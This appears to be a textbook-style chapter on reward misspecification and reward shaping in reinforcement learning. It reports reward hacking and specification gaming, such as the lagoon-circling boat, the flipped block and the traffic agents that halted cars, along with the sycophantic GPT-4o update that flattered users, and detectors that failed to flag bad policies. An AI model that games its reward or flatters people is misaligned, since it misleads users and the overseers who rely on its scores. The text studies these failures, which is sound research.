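None of this happens when all episodes have the same length. If the agent stays at the goal and goes on collecting 1 per step until step 200, finishing earns 210 and stalling 200. The difference is 10, as it was without the constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the general condition: a constant leaves the set of best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end also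 qualify. Hungry Thirsty always lasts 200 steps, so the reward [−1, −1, 0, 0] has the same best policies as [0, 0, 1, 1]. (Learning can still become harder, because Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, note that the agent then has to estimate how much time is left.)

Constants also get into rewards without anyone choosing them. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of equally long clips and fit the summed rewards to their choices. A constant adds the same amount to both sums, so the choices contain no information about it. Knox and colleagues point out that the fitted reward may therefore include any constant, even one that makes an agent avoid the goal instead of reaching it quickly.

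In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. One popular formula for that reward is always positive and another is always negative, while time after an episode ends counts as zero reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the positive formula to train a simulated robot arm on tasks it should have finished as fast as possible. The arm failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations to imitate.

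The same bias helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for every step it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the reward was a positive constant with no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly achieved. A researcher who saw only that score might well have concluded that the imitation reward was working.

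Negative rewards can be just as misleading. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents in some environments where an episode could end in several ways, not all of them successful. Agents with always-negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with neutral rewards, so they looked more efficient, but they succeeded less often.

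*DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for this kind of bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second, and one biased towards short episodes does the reverse.

### A boat race and a block

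One of the best-known cases of a misspecified reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI's researchers had included in a set of games for measuring how well algorithms could race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

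The reward was clearly misspecified, because circling the lagoon earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. The learning itself had gone well. The problem would be obvious to anyone watching the boat, but someone who read only the scores would think the agent was better than people at racing.

In a 2017 case, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that the reward did not require the top face to be above the bottom face, or the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They blame such behaviour on the reward, not the algorithm. They also warn that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that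 a poorer one misses, so a reward that worked for years could fail when the algorithm is upgraded.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed training rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a motorway, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right terms the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. They trained agents on each flawed reward, increased the size of the policy networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task, and recorded how the agents scored on the reward the researchers cared about.

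| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Did the task metric fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
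| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The task metric fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it dropped sharply at a certain network size. In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a slip road onto a motorway, and the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average commuting time because the cars on the slip road never reached their destinations.

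Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable by giving them finer control, better information or longer training. When the traffic agent had finer control over acceleration, its training return stayed about the same but the task metric fell. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information and slightly lowered the task metric. In Riverraid, the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement had done no harm as networks grew, but with longer training on that reward, the task metric rose and then fell.

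Checking in advance that the training reward correlated with the task metric would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in every environment tested except the merging task with average speed. The correlation was also higher when less than 1 per cent of training was complete than at the end. A designer who extrapolates from results for small networks will also miss a sharp drop, because it gives little warning.

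How serious some of these falls are depends on what counts as the real goal. The larger insulin policies lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient who can afford it might prefer the policy that Pan and colleagues count as worse. The study also used only one algorithm per task (PPO for traffic and the pandemic, SAC for insulin, and another method for Riverraid), so it provides little evidence about whether a different algorithm would have found the same flaws.

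When the task metric is unavailable, a designer might look for changes in behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag large differences between a new policy's actions and those of a trusted one. Each detector did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it had less than a 60 per cent chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

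Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical version of the same pattern. They model an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, but whose designer has supplied only limited information about what people want. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and disaster happens because the agent is highly capable. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the disaster and still produces something useful. They acknowledge that most cases of reward hacking in earlier work were benign and that designers could usually fix them by changing the reward. Their result depends on the agent optimising far better than the agents in those cases.

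### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward has also passed a company's tests and reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency to please known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

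OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

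Suppose a reward adds user feedback, with weight w, to a main signal. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer has the higher total once w exceeds 0.4. A small increase in w can therefore reverse the order, even if nobody intends to reward flattery.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

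The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that learned to flatter from these ratings will also get good ratings in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

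OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI described a stranger case, with better evidence about the cause. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that no evaluation or training metric had flagged the habit. OpenAI was investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar when a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

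The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response as they did elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same problem that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Designers can use this comparison to test whether a learned reward favours other unintended features, but only once they suspect a particular one.

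OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet during training, mentions of goblins and other creatures also became more common in other responses, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own outputs as examples to imitate. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop the model mentioning goblins.

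## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent given a bonus for progress can learn to collect the bonus repeatedly without completing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the reward on part of every lap. In a simulated soccer task from the same period, the designers rewarded an agent for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

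The arithmetic behind both failures is simple. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away. If it steps back and forth forever, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, its return is

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50$$

If the goal is ten steps away and worth 10, walking straight there has a return of only 18.7, so the agent does better by never reaching it.

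An obvious fix is to add a penalty of 1 for each step away. The return from pacing back and forth then drops to 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, or about 0.5. It stays positive because each penalty comes one step after the matching reward and so is discounted more.

### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping reward that removes the profit entirely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

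$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the pacing example, let the square further from the goal have potential 0 and the nearer one potential 1. A step forward earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and a step back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The step back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99, and the two rewards sum to zero.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Written out, the discounted shaping rewards are

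$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots$$

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does the corresponding term for every later state except the last. After T steps, all that remains of the total is

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of these two terms shrinks to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

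An agent may earn shaping rewards for doing nothing, yet this doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent starts five steps away, where Φ = −5. If it stands still, it earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards over an endless run is 0.05/0.01 = 5. If the agent walks to the goal instead, it earns 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 over its five steps, and the discounted sum is also 5, so the two choices differ only in the reward from the task itself.

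The guarantee also holds for each action separately. In the shaped task, the value of action a in state s is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this subtraction is the same under every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

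Given the identity, a good target for Φ(s) is the best policy's expected return from s. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train anything, so practical potentials are rough estimates of them.

Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tried half that value to see whether a poor estimate would still help. Both potentials sped up learning, and the better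 estimate helped more.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If an agent needs about t steps for the whole job and has collected n flags, the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is on average halfway to its next target. With t = 40 and two flags collected, the potential is −20. This rough formula also sped up learning, and a more carefully tuned estimate sped it up more. These grids had no walls, so distance was a good indicator of how many steps remained.

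### What necessity means

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping never changes the set of best policies. They also proved that any shaping reward without this form will make a worse policy look best in some environment. Apart from adding potential-based shaping, the only change to the rewards that preserves the best policies in every environment is multiplying them all by a positive number.

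The second half means only that no other form of shaping is safe for a designer who assumes nothing about how the environment works, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. People sometimes misread it as a ban on all other shaping, but many other rewards may be harmless in a particular environment. For example, if every step in a simple maze gives a reward of -1, a bonus of 10 for reaching the exit is not potential-based, but the shortest route out is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. However, a designer has to know the task well to use such a result, and potentials are appealing because they require no such knowledge.

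### Conditions that are easy to miss

#### Terminal states need a potential of zero

When an episode ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent finished. Suppose an agent at a state with potential 0 can leave by either of two doors. The first gives an environment reward of 1 and leads to a final state with potential 0. The second gives no environment reward and leads to a final state with potential 3. If γ is 0.99, the second door gives a shaping reward of 2.97, so the agent takes it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as Grześ proposed in 2017. Neither door then gives a shaping reward, so the agent takes the first.

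This condition also explains why adding a constant reward to every step is harmless in tasks that never end but can change the best policy in tasks that do. If every state has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.99, each step earns a shaping reward of exactly 1, so adding 1 per step to a task that never ends is potential-based shaping. In a task that ends, the terminal state must have a potential of zero, so the final step must earn a shaping reward of 100 to make up for all the later shaping rewards the agent gives up by finishing. If a designer adds 1 per step without this larger final reward, the agent may delay finishing to keep collecting the constant.

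If terminal potentials are set to zero in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that start in the same state and end without reaching it have the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The shaping can therefore guide the agent only through the timing of rewards within an episode. The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

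#### The discount factor has to match

Designers often write the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. Suppose γ is again 0.99 and an agent is next to a goal, in a state with potential 100, while the goal has potential zero. Under the correct formula, the shaping reward is −1 for each step the agent waits, which gives a discounted sum of −100 if it waits forever, and −100 at once if it enters the goal. These totals are equal, so the choice depends only on the reward for reaching the goal. Without γ, the shaping reward is 0 for waiting and still −100 for entering, so the agent will wait forever unless the goal's reward is more than 100.

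Rewards written by language models can have the same gap. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim invariance for its generated rewards, partly because they lack the discount correction. It also warns about milestone bonuses. Giving such a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it can still change which behaviour has the highest return.

#### Time limits count as endings

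Training runs usually cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the shaped return then depends on the potential of the state the agent is in at the cut-off. With γ at 0.99, 82 per cent of that potential remains in the return after 20 steps and 4 per cent after 324. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero at the cut-off as well.

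When an episode is cut off, the right potential for the last state depends on how the algorithm handles the cut-off. If the algorithm treats it as a real ending, the designer should set the last state's potential to zero. If the algorithm bootstraps, adding an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, the designer should leave the potential unchanged because the estimate already accounts for it.

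### Potentials that change, and potentials for actions

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential in force at each end of the step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

The terms still cancel because the agent gives up the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential learned from a model's judgements of images.

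Algorithms that store past steps in a replay buffer can break the cancellation. Suppose the agent moved from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, earning a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, and the designer's system later revises the second potential to 6. If the system updates only that end of the stored step, the shaping reward jumps to 3.94 and the guarantee no longer applies. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both ends from the current potential restores the correct form, but the algorithm then faces a slightly different problem after each revision. The theorem doesn't establish whether learning converges under these conditions. When the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, as learned potentials often do, the proof applies to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates. Bahrpeyma warns against applying the conclusion to the original task.

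The basic result does extend to several agents. Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

Wiewiora and others proposed potentials Φ(s, a) in 2003 so that designers could give advice about actions, such as "turn left here". Shaping then subtracts each action's potential from its value, which can reverse the order of the actions. If two actions are worth 10 and 11 and have potentials of 0 and 5, their shaped values are 10 and 6. The agent has to add the potentials back before it chooses, which recovers 10 and 11.

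### A flaw in turning advice into potentials

Most people find it easier to say "reward this move" than to invent a potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan and others proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential automatically. Their method reverses the sign of the advice, treats it as a reward, and learns the resulting return for each state and action as the potential. Once the estimates settle, the difference in potentials for a step equals the advice for that step. Harutyunyan and others argued that if all the potentials started at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back when choosing actions.

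Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The agent has to add back the current potential, because the initial one is correct only for the first step. They showed the effect on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that favoured moving away from it. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more.

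Adding back the current potential let the agent find the best policy even with bad advice, but it now learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The potentials for recommended actions start at zero and become more negative during training, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task's values and the advice's values separately, then chooses actions using their sum, with a weight on the advice that falls to zero during training. With PIES, the agent overcame the bad advice on the small grid, and good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers picked the settings that worked best for each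 kind of advice, and on the small grid they let bad advice fade ten times as fast as good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the settings this way in advance.

#### Curiosity bonuses in a long game

Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, cause similar problems. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potentials to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history. The method gives the bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all at the last step of the episode, so that overall they give no policy an advantage.

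Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this and other safe methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a curiosity bonus to find any. When all the bonuses were taken back at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point. A deduction at the last step has to be large enough to cancel the earlier bonuses after discounting. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of those bonuses. Taking each bonus back after one step worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus uncorrected. PIES did well at first, then worse as the bonus faded.

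Forbes and colleagues' method changes a bonus only when it would change whether an action rates above or below the policy's average. The critic estimates the game's rewards and the bonuses separately. If an action is worse than average on the game's rewards alone but better once bonuses are included, the method cuts the bonus until the action rates below average again. It raises the bonus in the opposite case. The total of the bonuses can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods don't allow.

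All the tested versions scored higher than the uncorrected bonus. The clearest gain was statistically significant and came from a version that phased in the correction during training, when the critic's estimates had become more accurate. The proof assumes an algorithm that settles only on policies that small changes cannot improve. It also assumes accurate values, so with a learned critic the guarantee depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

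### Safe shaping can slow learning down

These guarantees don't cover how fast an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount, for example by directing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. If a designer gets the sign wrong and gives higher potentials to states further from the goal, the theorem still guarantees that the best policy is unchanged, but the agent gets a reward for each early step in the wrong direction.

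Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained PPO agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava, where stepping into the lava ended the episode. The agents saw only the squares around them, either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path through the gap. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. A third shaping reward was a naive bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing moves back, like the bonus in the bicycle example. Each row of the table covers ten runs of three million steps.

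| Task and view | Shaping | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | None | 76% | 1 | 23% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 29% |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Naive bonus | 0% | 10 | 8% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | None | 71% | 2 | 19% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 71% | 1 | 58% |
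| Lava, 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 89% | 0 | 43% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | None | 96% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 93% | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 68% | 3 | – |

The naive bonus caused the old failure again. Moving back and forth between two squares took six actions, including turns. Repeating this cycle forever gave a discounted return of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus, ten on each task, learned to reach the goal.

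On the lava task, agents without shaping failed mostly because they couldn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential led agents through the gap, and they learned faster than agents with no shaping or with the straight-line potential. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated the shortest path from a full map that the agents couldn't see. The straight-line potential also used the agent's position on the map, but it didn't account for the lava and gave no clear benefit.

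Early in training, the shaped agents died more often because the potential is zero at terminal states. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal have the same discounted shaping total, so the best policy still avoids the lava, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned what rewards follow the step towards the goal.

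The failures with the shortest-path potential on the wall task are harder to explain. In three of the ten runs, the agent looped until time ran out. These episodes had a higher undiscounted total reward (2.5 to 2.8) than those that reached the goal (about 2.1), because with a negative potential even standing still earns a little at every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 so that standing still earned a negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and they don't know why. With so few runs, the difference in learning speed between this potential and no shaping was not statistically significant on the wall task.

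### A case where shaping provably helps

Theorists have paid much less attention to speed than to safety. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that good guidance can reduce the experience an agent needs, in a setting with a finite number of states and episodes of H steps. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the best achievable return V*(s) from each state. The guess may be too low, but only by a limited factor β:

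$$V^{*}(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm builds on UCBVI, which counts what has happened after each action, estimates the transition probabilities from those counts, and plans with the estimates. To encourage exploration, UCBVI adds a bonus that shrinks the more often an action has been tried. Gupta and colleagues scale this bonus by the guess Ṽ instead of the episode length, and they cap the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). The guess never enters the task's reward, so this is not potential-based shaping. The agent still approaches the best policy because the bonuses fade and the cap is never below the true value.

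The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the environment. Suppose the best achievable return from a junction is 0.9, and the cap on everything down the left corridor is 0.5. After a few visits, the agent's estimate for turning left falls below its estimate for turning right, and it stops going left. It never has to explore the rooms reachable only through that corridor.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their upper bound is

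$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

Here Ṽ_max is the largest guess, |A| is the number of actions, and S_remain is the set of states that the guess cannot rule out. A second term grows only logarithmically with T. The standard bound used for comparison has H² in place of HβṼ_max and includes all states, not only those in S_remain.

In a maze with episodes of 100 steps and a single reward of 1 at the exit, the factor in front of the square root falls from 10,000 to at most 150 if no guess exceeds 1 and β is 1.5. If the agent starts in the middle and can rule out half the maze, the square root also shrinks by about 29 per cent. These are reductions in an upper bound on regret, so regret itself may fall by much less.

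In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm had lower regret than the standard one. Shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor and could ignore one side, and less when there was only one way to go. Of the two changes, the cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

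Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors, so the simulations don't show whether a designer could produce guesses this good for a new task. The proof covers only their modified algorithm and gives no bound for PPO or DQN with a shaping reward added to the task's own, which is how most designers use shaping. Gupta and colleagues also observe that designers rarely use potential-based rewards and mostly rely on hand-made bonuses that may change the best policy.

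## Sparse rewards and the argument over shaping

Designers accept the risks of hand-made bonuses because an agent rewarded only for success may never succeed. Suppose a task consists of ten two-way choices, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if all ten are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of no success in its first 1,024. With 20 choices, the average rises to about a million episodes. Until the first success, every episode has a return of 0, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. In REINFORCE without a baseline, for example, every update is zero.

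Researchers call this the exploration problem. A shaping reward of 0.1 for each right choice would solve it here, because a random agent gets about five choices right per episode and can learn about each one separately. Researchers disagree about whether designers should add a shaping reward or keep the sparse reward and change something else.

### Two ways to reward success

The two most common sparse rewards are 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step until the agent reaches it. Without discounting, the first gives a return of 1 whether the agent takes 50 steps or 500. The second gives returns of −50 and −500, so only the second favors the faster route.

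Discounting removes this difference. If the agent reaches the goal at step T and the episode ends there, its return is γᵀ⁻¹ with the success reward. With −1 per step it is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{T-1}$$

This return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other return, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result assumes that episodes end only at the goal, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by ending an episode early.

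A reward of −1 per step and a reward of 1 on success can affect learning differently even when the best policy is the same. In a Q-learning table that starts at zero, −1 per step lowers the estimate for every action the agent tries. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries them next. With 1 on success, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal.

### Learning from failed attempts

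A hockey player who shoots wide of the net still learns how to hit the spot where the puck went. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, applied this idea to sparse rewards. Their method, often shortened to HER, works as follows:

1. The designer gives the policy and the value function the goal as an extra input, so that the same networks can learn to reach many goals.
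2. The agent attempts a goal and stores each step in its replay buffer, with a reward of −1 if the goal is not met and 0 if it is.
3. After the episode, the program works out which goal the final state would have met. If a robot was pushing a box, this is the place where the box ended up.
4. The program stores every step again with this new goal and recalculates the rewards. The final step now gets 0, so the failed attempt has become a success at something else.
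5. The algorithm trains on random batches that contain both versions.

The researchers first tried this on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, where every action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. Suppose the row starts as 0000 and the goal is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and then the second, which leaves 0110. All four rewards are −1. If the goal is changed to 0110, the last reward becomes 0, and the agent learns that flipping the second bit was right when the row was 0010. From many such examples, the network can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the goal. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with HER it solved it up to 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ patterns.

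HER requires an algorithm that can learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing one goal as if it had been pursuing another. DQN and SAC can do this because they learn from stored steps produced by older policies, but standard PPO and A2C need new data from the current policy. HER also requires a task in which almost any outcome could have been the goal, and a way to calculate the reward for a goal the agent did not attempt.

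#### A robot arm in 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that, like SAC, learns from a replay buffer. DDPG's policy outputs a single action for each state, so the algorithm explores by adding random noise to that action.

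DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. A curiosity bonus helped it make some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although for the lifting task half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. This later proved unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. HER also helped when the target never moved, but the agent learned faster when it practised with many targets.

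The choice of replacement goals mattered too. The best method replayed each step with four or eight goals the agent reached later in the same episode, and only this method solved sliding almost perfectly. Using more than eight goals worsened the results because the buffer held too few steps with the original goals. When the researchers moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with noise in the box's measured position, it succeeded in all five.

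They also replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on distance. If d is the distance from the object to the target before a step and d′ the distance after it, these had the form

$$r = \lambda d^{\,p} - (d')^{p}$$

With λ = 0 the reward penalises the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it rewards reducing the distance. DDPG solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

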